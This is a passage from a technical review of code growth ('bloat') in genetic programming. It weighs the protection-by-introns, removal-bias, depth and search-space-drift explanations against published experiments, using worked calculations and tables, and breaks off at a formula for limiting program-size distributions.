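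A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two trees each have 20 active nodes, one tree is 40 nodes long and the other 60, and any change to active code ruins the offspring. A single crossover cut misses the active code half the time in the short tree and two thirds of the time in the long one, so the long tree leaves 1.33 times as many intact offspring. If every offspring also receives two single-node mutations, the chances of survival fall to 1/8 and 8/27, and the ratio rises to 2.37. The long tree therefore displaces the short one faster, even though both leave fewer intact offspring than before.

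The experiment is strong because the added operator cannot change program size. It neither adds nor removes branches, so it cannot produce removal bias or move a program towards the longer, more numerous programs that the drift theory relies on. Since symmetric crossover and single-node mutation both leave the expected mean size unchanged, the mutations can only have sped up growth by making selection favour long programs more strongly. Damage that fell equally on programs of all lengths would instead mostly add noise to the fitness scores, which should weaken any existing link between size and reproduction.

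The mutations may still have affected growth indirectly. Programs grow fastest once improvements become hard to find, so mutations that stopped progress earlier would also make the rapid growth start earlier, which is consistent with most theories of bloat. Soule and Heckendorn called their result strong evidence for the protection hypothesis, but it does not show how much of the growth under crossover alone is due to protection.

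### Why non-destructive crossover was a less clean test

Earlier experiments had removed the damage instead of adding to it. In non-destructive crossover, the system replaces any offspring that is less fit than its parent with a copy of the parent. Idle code then has nothing to protect against, because the parent survives even when its offspring is damaged. If protection were the only cause of growth, programs should stop growing.

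In *Removal Bias*, Soule and Foster (1998) used two forms of non-destructive crossover to separate the causes of code growth. Their results supported protection by inviable code and removal bias as distinct causes, and they found both contributing to growth in at least two problems. In his dissertation of the same year, Soule concluded that removal bias was large enough to account for the growth that protection left unexplained.

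A slowdown is hard to interpret because it can occur even when protection plays no part in growth. Suppose that 80 percent of crossovers are destructive and that the harmless ones add two nodes on average, for reasons unrelated to protection. In an ordinary run where every program undergoes crossover, damaged offspring soon die out. The surviving lines have had a harmless crossover in every generation, so they grow by about two nodes per generation. Under the non-destructive rule, most lines survive by being copied. Only one in five changes in a given generation, so average growth falls by four fifths, to 0.4 nodes per generation.

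A slowdown under non-destructive crossover is therefore weak evidence for protection, because the rule also reduces the number of changes that reach the next generation. Any growth that remains is more informative, because the rule shields every program from destructive crossover, so that growth must have another cause. Soule and Heckendorn's added mutations avoid the problem with slowdowns because they increase the damage without changing crossover.

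### How removal bias makes programs longer

Removal bias comes from an asymmetry between the branch that crossover cuts away and the branch that it puts in. The eleven-node program from the opening section shows how it works:

`((x / 2) + 3) + 0 * (y + 1)`

Suppose a population consists entirely of copies of this program. Its eleven possible crossover points are the tops of branches with 11, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 nodes, so the average branch has 3 nodes. The incoming branch is a random branch from an identical program, so it also has 3 nodes on average.

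Three of the points are safe because they lie below the multiplication by zero. The branches there have 3, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 1⅔. On average, a safe crossover therefore removes 1⅔ nodes and inserts 3, so the offspring has 12⅓ nodes. At the eight other points, the average branch has 3½ nodes and the average offspring has 10½. Across all eleven points, the offspring still average exactly 11 nodes, as the size equation requires. But if selection discards the damaged offspring, the remaining programs are longer on average than their parents.

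This happens because a branch removed from inside an inviable region cannot be larger than the region, while the branch that replaces it can be any size. Protection plays no role in this example, since all the parents are identical and therefore equally protected. Protection can cause growth only if some parents are longer than others, whereas removal bias creates longer programs even when the parents have the same length.

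Inviable code is the clearest case, but the argument holds whenever removing more code tends to do more harm. Suppose that the outgoing and incoming branches are each equally likely to have 3 or 11 nodes, and that the offspring survives 60 percent of the time after losing the small branch and 20 percent of the time after losing the large one. Three quarters of the survivors will then have lost the small branch. On average, survivors will have lost 5 nodes and gained 7. If large incoming branches were just as harmful as large outgoing ones, survivors would also have gained 5 nodes on average and would not grow. Soule and Foster expected removal bias wherever an operator removes a section of variable size and replaces it, which includes subtree mutation as well as crossover.

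Soule and Heckendorn looked for this asymmetry by relating the sizes of removed and added branches to the resulting change in fitness. The larger the removed branch, the worse the change in fitness tended to be. The correlation was much weaker for added branches, as removal bias requires.

The measurement cannot separate the size of the cut branch from its position. A branch that starts near the root contains much of the tree, so large removals are mostly near the root. The harm might come from losing a lot of code or from changing a part of the program that everything else depends on. *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) generalised removal bias into a theory based on depth.

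Soule and Heckendorn also thought their measurements seemed to refute the drift hypothesis. If programs grew only because long ones are more numerous, the size of the offspring should matter however it came about, so adding a large branch should help preserve fitness about as much as removing a small one. They did not find that the two effects were similar.

This is good evidence against drift as a description of a single crossover. It is weaker evidence against the whole hypothesis, which concerns the number of programs of each size, because the experiment sampled only programs within one crossover of those that evolution had already shaped. A population can take many such steps during a run.

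Size-fair crossover keeps the incoming branch close in size to the one it replaces, so a program that loses a small branch cannot gain a very large one. Langdon, in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, found that it considerably reduced the increase in program size without making the search perform worse. Removal bias predicts this result, but the result is not a direct test of removal bias because it also fits drift and protection. Under drift, a population that can only take small steps in size will reach long programs more slowly. Under protection, long programs may still have the advantage, but crossover produces fewer of them for selection to favour.

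Soule found that sparser trees grew faster, and removal bias may explain why. In a full tree of 31 nodes, where every function takes two inputs, a random branch has 4.2 nodes on average. If the same 31 nodes form a chain with a single leaf hanging off each function, the average is 8.7. Branches in the chain also vary much more in size, so the typical incoming branch is larger than the small removals that programs tend to survive by a wider margin. This explanation is tentative because trees of different shapes also differ in depth and in how their active code is arranged.

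### Why the top of the tree stops changing

Soule and Heckendorn also concluded from their results that the nodes near the root become effectively fixed in the very early generations. They regarded this as a serious disadvantage of representing programs as trees.

Large removals do the most harm, and replacing a node near the root usually means removing a large branch. Offspring with a new top section therefore rarely survive. Such offspring also become rarer as trees grow. Crossover can replace a node only by cutting at that node or at one above it. A node two levels below the root has three such points, whatever the size of the tree: the node itself, its parent and the root. If crossover points are chosen uniformly, one of these three is picked 7.5 percent of the time in a 40-node tree and 0.75 percent in a 400-node tree.

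The root and the nodes just below it are usually active, so the dilution that protects active code from damage also makes them less likely to be improved. They become fixed while the population still consists of small and mostly poor programs. If the root is `+` in a problem whose best solution has `*` at the top, later generations must build the solution underneath the addition or cancel it. Nordin and Banzhaf's linear programs have no root, but an early instruction that many later ones depend on might become just as hard to replace.

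### Mutation per program and per instruction

Conversely, the dilution argument predicts that idle code should lose its advantage if the number of mutations rises in proportion to length. Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, compared the two rules in a simulated ecosystem.

The ecosystem is a grid on which resources regrow. Agents look for resources, move, reproduce, and die when their supplies run out. Each agent acts according to a program of up to 27 instructions, written as a string of letters. Four instructions make the agent look in different directions, `M` makes it move and `X` makes it reproduce. A program spreads if the agents that carry it leave more descendants, and no formula scores it. There is no crossover, and an offspring inherits its parent's program either unchanged or with one random instruction altered, added or deleted.

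In most versions of this world, idle code puts an agent at a disadvantage because the agent can execute only a few instructions per turn, and a useless one wastes part of the turn. Programs that contained such code were selected against. Some programs did expand until they filled the available memory, but this growth was not bloat, because the extra `M` instructions made their agents fitter.

The exception occurred when reproduction used no resources and succeeded whenever there was room. Successful agents reproduced and died within their first turn. In the run that Stevenson describes, an agent could execute two instructions per turn, so nothing after the second instruction ran. The program `XM`, which reproduces and then moves, dominated at first. After 20,000 generations, increasingly long programs emerged and quickly displaced it, although they executed the same instructions. The agent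 population stayed the same size.

In that run, one birth in 30 involved a mutation. If any change to the two executed instructions is fatal, `XM` loses 3.3 percent of its offspring to mutation. A program of 27 instructions loses 2/27 of that, or about 0.25 percent. The long program therefore has an advantage of about 3 percent per generation, which compounds to a factor of 23 over 100 generations.

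These numbers fit the speed of the takeover but make the long wait before it puzzling. Adding a third instruction already reduces the loss by a third, and random additions must have produced many three-instruction programs in the early generations. Stevenson gives no reason for the delay.

Stevenson then reran the same case with the mutation probability applied to each instruction separately, and longer programs lost their advantage. The minimum length of two instructions cannot explain why longer programs won under only one of the mutation rules, because it was the same under both. That minimum had offered a simpler explanation of the growth, since a program that needs both of its instructions cannot get shorter and survive, and random additions and deletions might therefore have pushed lengths upwards.

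Idle code may also help when mutations delete instructions. If a mutation deletes the first `M` from `XMM`, the second `M` moves up and the program still works. Later instructions can thus replace deleted ones as well as absorb mutations. Replacements would still be useful when each instruction mutates separately, so the lack of any advantage in that run suggests that they contributed little.

The evidence is narrow. Stevenson presents one representative run, repeated under the second rule, from a single regime in which agents live for less than a turn. The programs were short and had only two active instructions. Stevenson also does not report whether the per-instruction probability was lowered to keep the total amount of mutation similar. If it stayed at 1 in 30, `XM` would lose 6.6 percent of its offspring instead of 3.3 percent, and the two runs would differ in the amount of damage as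 well as in how it was spread. But a higher overall rate seems unlikely to remove the advantage of length by itself, because with a fixed number of changes per program, more mutation should increase that advantage.

Stevenson suggests that the unexecuted instructions might also serve as raw material for later adaptations. These instructions accumulated in the runs, but the runs don't show that evolution used them.

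### Uniform operators in larger programs

Larger programs offer a more realistic setting, though it is harder to change only one thing at a time. In *ULTRA!*, Spector and Helmuth (2013) set out to design an operator that would leave no part of a program protected from change. They trace the idea to a conversation about programs that bloat as a protection against crossover, in which Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of biology, asked why anyone would do it that way. Variation in living things is not fully uniform, but Spector and Helmuth thought it uniform enough to avoid some of the problems of genetic programming.

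The ULTRA operator treats each parent as a flat sequence of symbols, even if the program is nested. It copies symbols from one parent and, at each step, has a small chance of switching to the other. When it switches, it may also shift its position slightly. It then gives every symbol in the result the same chance of mutating and repairs any unbalanced parentheses. The tests used Push, a language in which any program with balanced parentheses is valid. The probabilities of switching and mutating were both 1 percent per symbol in three of the four test problems and 5 percent in the factorial problem. A program twice as long therefore receives about twice as many changes.

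The table compares ULTRA with the usual subtree operators. In the first problem, programs predict how much of a drug the body absorbs. In Pagie-1, they try to reproduce a mathematical function of two variables.

| Problem | Program size, subtree operators | Program size, ULTRA | Runs solved, subtree operators | Runs solved, ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug absorption | grows steadily | falls early, then stays level | no exact solution sought | no exact solution sought |
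| Pagie-1 | nears the limit of 500 within 50 generations | falls to about 50, then climbs towards 100 | 0 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Factorial | nears the limit of 500 after about 100 generations | roughly constant | 32 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| 6-multiplexer | grows from the start | falls early, then levels off | 85 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

ULTRA kept programs small on all four problems. On the drug problem, it gave lower errors on both training and new data. It did worse on the 6-multiplexer, so keeping programs small did not guarantee a better search.

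The per-node formula predicts the early fall in size. At a mutation rate of 1 percent, a program with 100 active symbols escapes mutation 37 percent of the time, and one with 50 escapes 61 percent. Shorter active code therefore has an advantage from the start, even without introns.

However, ULTRA changes recombination as well as mutation. When it switches between parents, it continues from roughly the same position, so it does not replace a tiny branch with an enormous one. This removes most of the opportunity for removal bias along with the protection. The results fit both explanations and do not show how much each contributed. Stevenson's experiment used far smaller programs but changed only the mutation rule.

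A less drastic approach is to keep subtree operators and apply them more often to larger trees. Spector and Helmuth mention earlier attempts at this but saw little demonstrated benefit. Those operators also remained sensitive to depth. Replacing a large branch removes every node beneath it, so making the number of replacements proportional to tree size does not give each node an equal and independent risk of being replaced.

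*Exploiting disruption aversion to control code bloat* (2005) compared three algorithms that perform several crossovers on the same program. It reported support for popular theories of code growth and presented multiple crossovers as a practical way to contain it. According to the dilution formula, however, multiple crossovers cancel the protection from idle code only if the number of cuts rises with program length. Going from one cut per program to four, regardless of length, should increase the benefit of idle code, as the extra single-node mutations did.

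If uniform operators remove protection, one might worry that useful programs will no longer survive long enough to improve. Later work on Push programs gives some reason to doubt this. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, introduced an operator that first considers adding a new instruction next to each existing one and then considers deleting each instruction in the enlarged program. If the addition rate is a and the deletion rate is d, the expected length changes by a factor of

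(1 + a)(1 − d)

A program's length stays the same on average when the deletion rate d equals a/(1 + a), where a is the addition rate. With a = 0.09, d is 0.0826. At that rate, a program with 20 active instructions keeps all of them only 18 percent of the time, and the additions may do further damage.

Despite these high rates, the size-neutral version succeeded in significantly more runs than the group's usual operators on 9 of 25 programming problems and was never significantly worse. A version that shortened programs by about 2 percent per generation did about as well, but one that lengthened them by about 2 percent was significantly worse than the size-neutral version on two problems. The usual operators also worked instruction by instruction, but at lower rates, so the experiment did not compare search with and without protection. Push programs may also be unusually tolerant of damage,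 because an instruction that lacks the inputs it needs does nothing instead of causing an error.

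## Experiments that bar or remove non-functional code

Researchers have also tested the protection hypothesis more directly, by removing the supposedly protective code. *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) examined inviable code, which cannot affect the output whatever replaces it. When Luke prevented this code from propagating, the trees grew more.

The protection hypothesis predicts that code growth will slow if the system prevents offspring from inheriting padding, and that it will stop if protection by inviable code is the only cause. A padded lineage needs several generations of better survival to displace its rivals, so longer programs lose their advantage if their offspring don't inherit the padding.

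### Idle code as a result of growth

Luke argued that a rise in inviable code is an expected result of tree growth, not its cause as others had thought, and that trees grow for some other reason.

A simple model shows why this is plausible. Suppose that each function in a tree has a 5 percent chance of cancelling any given branch directly below it, as a multiplication does when its other input is always zero. Everything beneath a cancelled branch is inviable too. A node therefore stays viable only if none of the functions above it cancels the path to it, and at depth d the probability of that is 0.95^d. (The root has depth 0.)

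| Depth of node | Chance that the node is inviable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 30 | 79% |

So trees that get deeper fill up with inviable code even if it gives them no advantage. This weakens a common argument for protection, that introns and program length rise together. Banzhaf and colleagues reported that introns made up about half the code early in a run and nearly all of it later, which fits both explanations. Only an intervention can distinguish between them, so Luke's experiment matters more than further measurements of the amount of idle code.

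Under this model, inviable code that first appears as a by-product of growth could still protect the program that contains it and speed up later growth. Luke's result also counts against this possibility, because if the code had sped up growth, barring it would have slowed growth at least somewhat.

### Growth in a tree without introns

Luke's 2000 paper proposed a more general theory of growth in which introns are merely a symptom. In 2003, Luke presented evidence that he said directly contradicted intron theories for tree-based genetic programming, and used the data to build a new model in which bloat is a function of the average depth at which crossover or mutation changes a tree. Changes far from the root are less likely to hurt the offspring's chances of surviving. The depth of the change also correlates strongly with the parents' average size and the size of the branch removed, both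 of which directly affect the offspring's size.

The following program has 15 nodes, all of them active:

`1 + x * (1 + x * (1 + x * (1 + x)))`

It computes 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴. Suppose the system scores it on values of x between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing the first `1` with `0` changes the output by 1. Replacing the last `1` with `0` changes it by x³, which is at most 1/8 in size, because that `1` is multiplied by x three times before it reaches the root. The table gives the effect of a cut just below each of the four additions, assuming the new branch's value differs from the old one's by at most 1.

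| Depth of cut | Sizes of the two branches at that depth | Largest possible change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 13 nodes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 9 nodes | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 nodes | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1 and 1 nodes | 1/8 |

Cuts at the even depths follow the same trend less regularly, since some of them replace the `x` in a multiplication.

If a population consists entirely of copies of this program, and offspring survive only when the cut is at depth 4 or deeper, 8 of the 15 possible cuts qualify. These cuts remove 2.5 nodes on average. The incoming branch is chosen at random from an identical tree and averages 4.7 nodes, so surviving offspring average 17.2 nodes, compared with 15 for their parents. The seven shallower cuts remove 7.3 nodes on average and leave offspring averaging 12.4 nodes, which selection discards.

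Parent size separately affects which offspring survive. Replacing the last `x` with `x * (1 + x)` adds a term x⁵, which changes the output by at most 1/32. The longer program has 19 nodes, and 12 of its 19 possible cuts are at depth 4 or deeper. If the two programs score about equally well, 63 percent of the longer program's offspring survive, compared with 53 percent of the shorter program's. Survivors therefore come disproportionately from large parents, in addition to having lost small branches.

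Like the protection hypothesis, the second part of this argument holds that a large program leaves more undamaged offspring because more of the possible cuts are harmless. The protection hypothesis attributes this to idle code, whereas Luke's model attributes it to the cuts' distance from the root and so does not treat introns as the cause of growth.

This account also differs from removal bias, which attributes the damage to the amount of code removed. In the example, replacing either the first or the last `1` removes one node, but replacing the first can do eight times as much damage. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by removing branches of equal size at different depths and comparing the damage.

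How well depth protects a program from the effects of a change must depend on the functions in the tree. In `x + (x + (x + x))`, a change to the last `x` reaches the root undiminished. In a Boolean tree made of exclusive-or, which returns true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, flipping any input flips the output, however deep the input is. Luke's model should therefore predict less growth with such functions than with functions that reduce or block the effects of changes. Equally fast growth with both kinds would be hard to reconcile with the model.

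### Code that is almost idle

A ban on inviable code still allows other code that can protect a program from damage in much the same way. Suppose a program ends in `+ 0.001 * B`, where B is a large branch whose value stays between −1 and 1. Deleting B changes the output slightly, so B is active code and the ban does not apply to it. But replacing B with any other branch in the same range changes the output by at most 0.002. If B is large enough, most cuts in the program would fall inside it and do almost no damage.

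Boolean programs can contain similar code, even though each output is either right or wrong. The 6-multiplexer has 64 possible combinations of inputs. A branch that runs only when four particular input variables are true affects four of those combinations, so even the worst replacement can make the program wrong on only four more.

If selection favours any code that protects a program from harmful changes, a ban on inviable code, which protects perfectly, may lead selection to favour code that protects only partly. Continued growth under such a ban therefore refutes the claim that inviable code is the only thing that makes long programs safer, but not the broader theory that programs grow because extra code protects them.

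How well almost-idle code protects a program depends on the selection method. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program that loses 0.1 percent of its fitness loses 0.1 percent of its expected copies. Tournaments compare only ranks, so a tiny loss of fitness can greatly reduce a program's chance of being selected. Suppose half the population has the same undamaged program and tournaments have seven entrants. An undamaged program in a tournament wins 28 percent of the time if ties are broken at random. A program that ranks just below it can win only if all six rivals are damaged too, which happens less than 2 percent of the time. Almost-idle code therefore protects poorly late in a run that uses tournaments, unless the scoring ignores small errors.

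Substitution also fails to explain why the trees grew more. Suppose a program has eight active nodes, and a cut to active code leaves the offspring undamaged 20 percent of the time. If the padding is inviable, increasing it from eight nodes to 16 raises the share of undamaged offspring from 60 to 73 percent, a gain of 22 percent. If the padding is almost idle and a cut there is harmless only 60 percent of the time, the share rises from 40 to 47 percent, a gain of 17 percent. At any given length, weaker protection gives extra code a smaller relative advantage, so almost idle code should produce slower growth than inviable code would. The increase that Luke observed therefore remains evidence against protection by inviable code as the main cause.

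One possible explanation for the increase is that inviable code makes large removals safer. In the earlier example of removal bias, offspring survived 60 percent of small removals and 20 percent of large ones, so the survivors gained two nodes on average. Suppose the mix of branch sizes stays the same, but nine tenths of the cuts fall in inviable code, where all removals are harmless. The survival rates become 96 and 92 percent, and the survivors gain less than 0.1 node on average. Barring inviable code would widen the gap in survival again and restore the faster growth. This is a conjecture, but it explains the direction of the result, whether large removals do more harm because of their size or their depth.

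### Removing kinds of intron one at a time

In *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, Harries and Smith (1998) added explicitly defined introns to trees to help measure what introns do, then systematically negated various forms of intron behaviour. Removing introns slowed program growth but did not stop it, so they concluded that introns are a cause of growth but not the only one.

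Harries and Smith agree with Luke that trees grow without introns, but disagree with him about whether introns add to the growth. Luke targeted the spread of inviable code, while Harries and Smith targeted several forms of intron behaviour. Inoperative code may speed up growth while inviable code slows it down, although there is no obvious reason why inoperative code, which gives less protection, should contribute more. The systems may also have differed in their functions, selection methods and ways of disabling the code, any of which could affect growth independently.

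The slowdown does not prove that protection contributed to growth, for the same reason as with non-destructive crossover. Cuts inside introns are a major source of harmless changes, so negating introns may remove growth unrelated to any reproductive advantage for long programs.

Removing one kind of intron at a time can make introns look less important than they are. For example, in a program with 20 active nodes and 180 introns, split evenly between two kinds, a single cut would miss the active code 90 percent of the time. With either kind removed, the cut would still miss 82 percent of the time, so each kind seems to contribute only 8 percentage points. Removing both would lower the chance to zero. The growth that remains after every kind is removed is more informative, so Harries and Smith's conclusion that removing introns does not eliminate growth is the stronger part of their case against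 protection as a complete explanation.

### Whether the search needs its idle code

Introns can help a lineage of programs without helping the search. Suppose a cut in active code damages the offspring 80 percent of the time, improves it 1 percent of the time and otherwise has no effect, while a cut in an intron never has an effect. The table compares a program of 20 active nodes with a version padded with introns to 200 nodes. Each program has 1,000 offspring, and each offspring is cut once.

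| | No introns | 180 introns |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged offspring | 800 | 80 |
| Undamaged offspring | 200 | 920 |
| Improved offspring | 10 | 1 |

The padded program leaves 4.6 times as many undamaged offspring as the other and will displace it. But once it has taken over, the population finds improvements only a tenth as often.

Introns can help the search if it would otherwise lose its best programs. If selection gives each of these programs two copies per generation, the unpadded version leaves 0.4 undamaged offspring on average and soon disappears, while the padded version leaves 1.84 and spreads. But a system can also keep its best program by copying it unchanged into the next generation, a practice known as *elitism*. Padding then loses much of its benefit but still slows improvement.

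Non-functional code may also provide raw material, since a later change can bring it into use. A system that deletes the code loses both this material and the code's protective effect, so if its results get worse, either loss could be the cause.

One can avoid both losses by removing the code only from the copy of the program that the computer runs. Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf did this with linear programs. Take a program whose answer is the final value of `r1`:

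1. `r1 = r2 * 3`
2. `r3 = r2 + 1`
3. `r1 = r3 * r3`
4. `r2 = r1 - 4`

The procedure works backwards through the program and tracks which registers still affect the result. At the end only `r1` does, so it drops instruction 4, which writes to `r2`. It keeps instruction 3, which writes to `r1` using `r3`. Now only `r3` matters, so it keeps instruction 2, which writes to `r3` using `r2`. Now only `r2` matters, so it drops instruction 1, which writes to `r1`. The computer runs two instructions instead of four and gets the same answer.

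Skipping idle instructions during scoring leaves the score unchanged, and the complete program still breeds, so the search proceeds exactly as before but uses less computing time. If 90 percent of the instructions are idle, scoring takes about a tenth of the time. The procedure misses introns such as `r1 = r1 + 0`, which write to a register that matters but do not change its value. Brameier and Banzhaf also found linear solutions more compact than tree solutions. They attributed this partly to the reuse of intermediate results and partly to the idle instructions, which put indirect pressure on the active code to stay short. Nordin and Banzhaf had already described this compression, a possible benefit of idle code that would be lost if the idle code were deleted from the breeding copy.

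The evidence on deleting non-functional code from the breeding copy is mixed. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, cite Koza's 1992 book for the observation that pruning introns in every generation significantly reduces performance. They mention protection as the usual explanation, but the loss of raw material would also explain the drop.

Removing idle code had a more extreme effect in enzyme genetic programming, where it left no fully correct solutions. Here, a program is a collection of components, each with a description of the components it should take its inputs from. A component is idle if nothing takes input from it, but a later change elsewhere can bring it into use. Removing idle components therefore discards code that is unusually easy to reuse, so the result is little evidence about code that could never have become active.

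"Fully correct" is also a strict standard. *Experimental Results and Analysis*, a chapter on the technique, describes test problems such as adders and a two-bit multiplier, all specified by complete truth tables. The multiplier has four inputs and four outputs, so its table contains 16 rows and 64 output values, and a program that gets 63 of them right is not fully correct. Removing idle code might therefore eliminate every fully correct solution while lowering the quality of the programs only moderately.

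Harries and Smith used what they had learned from negating introns to develop a system that kept unnecessary bloat to a minimum. They also reported that alternative selection schemes and recombination operators improved both performance and program size over the standard methods. Silva and Costa (2009) restricted growth with a limit on depth or size that rises and falls with the best solution found so far. The limit starts low, and the system rejects any offspring that exceeds it unless the offspring is the best program yet. Extra code can therefore raise the limit only if the program also scores better, and idle code does not improve the score. In early tests on a regression problem and a three-bit parity problem, a depth limit of this kind kept trees small without making the solutions worse. A version that limited the number of nodes made good solutions harder to find on the parity problem.

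Sticky crossover, a gentler crossover designed for linear programs, offers some further evidence. It exchanges only groups of instructions that have the same position and length in both parents. *Evolvability in Evolutionary Computation*, a survey chapter, reports Hansen's finding that it performed better on a wide range of regression problems and produced programs with fewer introns. This fits the idea that idle code is useful mainly as a defence against disruptive crossover. But exchanging equal lengths also leaves program length unchanged, so idle code cannot accumulate through unequal exchanges. Better solutions may also need more of the available instructions, which would leave fewer of them idle.

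### Search without crossover or parents

Ratle and Sebag removed crossover to see whether the search would still produce introns or suffer without them. Their method uses a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. One rule might allow an expression to be either a variable or an operator applied to two further expressions. The system chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight. In every generation, it builds 500 new programs from scratch, so no program has offspring for an intron to protect. After scoring the programs, it multiplies the weight of an option by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that use it and divides the weight by 1.001 for each of the two worst that do. Small random changes to the weights keep the search from settling too early.

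The task was to recover a law from materials science. A spring and a damper in parallel respond to a constant force F with a displacement of

u(t) = (F / K) · (1 − e^(−Kt/C))

where K describes the spring, C the damper and t is time. Ratle and Sebag compared their method with standard elitist genetic programming, which used 2,000 programs, tournaments of three and a crossover probability of 0.9. Both methods could evaluate two million programs per run, and each had 20 runs.

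Standard genetic programming never found the law. Its programs shrank at first and then grew exponentially until the end of the run, while the grammar-based programs stayed almost constant in size. A version with separate weights for each level of the tree found the law, or an algebraically equivalent formula, in 5 of 20 runs. In most of its other runs, it settled on a formula that lacked the exponential but still fitted the examples closely. That formula also fitted new examples almost perfectly in three of four cases and acceptably in the fourth.

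Ratle and Sebag concluded that efficient search does not require intron growth, which might be a side effect of evolution by crossover. Their results support the first claim for this problem. The standard runs are also consistent with it, since the best program became very small although most of the population was very large. Larger related programs may still have helped to produce it.

The difference between five successes and none is much weaker evidence about introns. The grammar allowed only expressions with consistent physical units, which ruled out adding seconds to metres, for example, and this alone makes the search much easier. Ratle and Sebag say their method also did better than crossover with a grammar, but they give no figures. The version with a single set of weights for the whole tree found the law in none of its 20 runs, so removing crossover was not enough.

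The constant size may also be partly due to how the system updates the weights. It counts whether a program uses an option, not how often, so with a single set of weights, a program with fifty multiplications raises the weight of multiplication no more than a program with five. An advantage for long programs would therefore have little effect on later generations. Separate weights for each level can reflect such an advantage, because a long program uses options that continue the tree at depths where a short one stops. The run was also long enough for this to matter, since an option used by one more of the best programs than of the worst in every generation would become about 55 times as heavy over the 4,000 generations.

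Crossover may not be the decisive difference either. Stevenson's ecosystem had no crossover, yet its programs still accumulated instructions that never ran. Each offspring there inherited its parent's program, including the idle code, whereas the grammar-based system built every program from scratch. Protection requires programs to be copied with changes, because otherwise code that makes a change harmless cannot spread along with the code it protects.

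## Explanations of growth that need no protection

Trees kept growing when Luke barred inviable code and when Harries and Smith disabled introns, so protection by inactive code cannot be the only cause of growth. Two theories explain growth without protection. The search-space drift theory attributes it to the abundance of long programs, and the crossover bias theory attributes it to the failure of tiny ones.

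### Most equally good programs are long

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection makes the programs grow. The runs used the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which a program steers an artificial ant around a grid. The program's fitness is the number of food pellets the ant eats, up to 89. A follow-up, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), reached the same conclusion for runs that used mutation.

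Tackett had found much the same, and it follows from the size equation for symmetric crossover, but the explanation was new. Once improvements become rare, a run mostly finds programs exactly as fit as those it already has. In a later tutorial, Langdon showed this in 50 runs on a polynomial problem. Average program length increased in most generations, and the best fitness stayed the same in most. At this stage, the search wanders among equally fit programs, and far more of these are long than short.

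The number of possible programs rises quickly with program size. Suppose there are four functions, each with two inputs, and four kinds of leaf. A tree of 11 nodes has five functions and six leaves, which can form 42 shapes, so there are about 176 million such programs. A tree of 13 nodes can have 132 shapes, which gives about 8.9 billion programs, about 50 times as many. If the same fraction of programs solves the problem at both sizes, there are also about 50 times as many solutions with 13 nodes as with 11.

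The theory depends on that fraction staying roughly constant. Langdon reports that it does for random trees above a threshold size, which varies with the problem and the level of fitness. For programs that are lists of instructions, he proves that the distribution of outputs converges as programs get longer. He illustrates the proof with a machine with two registers, R0 and R1, each holding 0 or 1. Every instruction combines the two values with AND, NAND, OR or NOR and writes the result to one of the registers. The final value of R0 is the program's output.

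Suppose both registers start at 0. R0 still holds 0 with probability 75 percent after one random instruction, 62.5 percent after two, about 56 percent after three, and 50.05 percent after ten. Each further instruction halves the distance from 50 percent, so random programs of 20 and 200 instructions give practically the same mix of answers. Other machines settle much more slowly. Langdon notes that some settle only when program length is exponential in memory size, so the premise could fail on them at the program lengths that real runs reach.

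The larger number of good long programs does not by itself explain growth, because a search alters the programs it has instead of drawing new ones from the whole space. If the fraction of good programs is the same at every size, a longer offspring is no more likely to be good than a shorter one. Programs then grow only if the variation operator produces longer offspring more often, which symmetric subtree crossover does not do on average. Under this crossover, the number of good programs at each size can therefore matter mainly below the threshold size, where good programs are scarce and short offspring are likely to fail.

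### Searches that keep only one program

Drift should not require a population, and Langdon (1998) tested this on the ant problem. He compared a search that used a population with hill climbing, which alters a single program and keeps the new version if it is good enough, and with simulated annealing, which also accepts some worse versions but rarely much worse ones. Each method used two kinds of subtree mutation, one with no bias towards any particular length and one that did not push programs to grow or shrink.

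| Search | Unbiased mutation | Length-neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | programs grew | no growth |
| Hill climbing, two versions | programs grew | no growth |
| Population | programs grew | programs grew |

Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes. An operator with no length bias tends to sample bigger trees, because there are more of them, and this is enough to make a single program grow. In a population, longer programs also have an advantage because they can usually reproduce more accurately.

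Protection does not explain the growth under hill climbing. A hill climber keeps its current program until it finds an acceptable replacement, however many damaged offspring it tries first. It has no population of competing programs, so a fragile program cannot lose out to a sturdier one. Removal bias could still explain the growth, since it can also occur under subtree mutation. The result is therefore good evidence that programs can grow without protection, but it does not show that drift is the cause.

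The result in the bottom right cell of the table supports protection, or something close to it, as an explanation. With the length-neutral mutation, programs grew only when they had to compete, and Langdon's second cause is essentially the advantage that Nordin and Banzhaf had included in their formula. Ordinary crossover also leaves the average length unchanged, so it resembles the length-neutral mutation more than the other mutation.

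Langdon's survey of the ant problem shows that short solutions can be fragile. There are 12 solutions with 11 nodes. Changing a single node in any of them, while keeping the tree's shape, produces an ant that never eats more than 36 of the 89 pellets and usually eats fewer than 24. These programs score as well as any other solution, but most of their altered offspring score poorly. A longer solution could therefore outcompete them even if evolution found both at the same time.

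### The sizes that crossover produces

Crossover leaves the average program size unchanged, but unequal exchanges, like the one that left a single `y`, make the sizes vary more. Repeated crossover without selection produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones.

Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out the distribution that the population approaches. Their formula covers trees in which every function takes the same number of inputs and crossover chooses all nodes with equal probability:

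Pr{n} = (1 − ap) · C(an + 1, n) · (1 − p)^((a − 1)n + 1) · p^n

The symbols are as follows:

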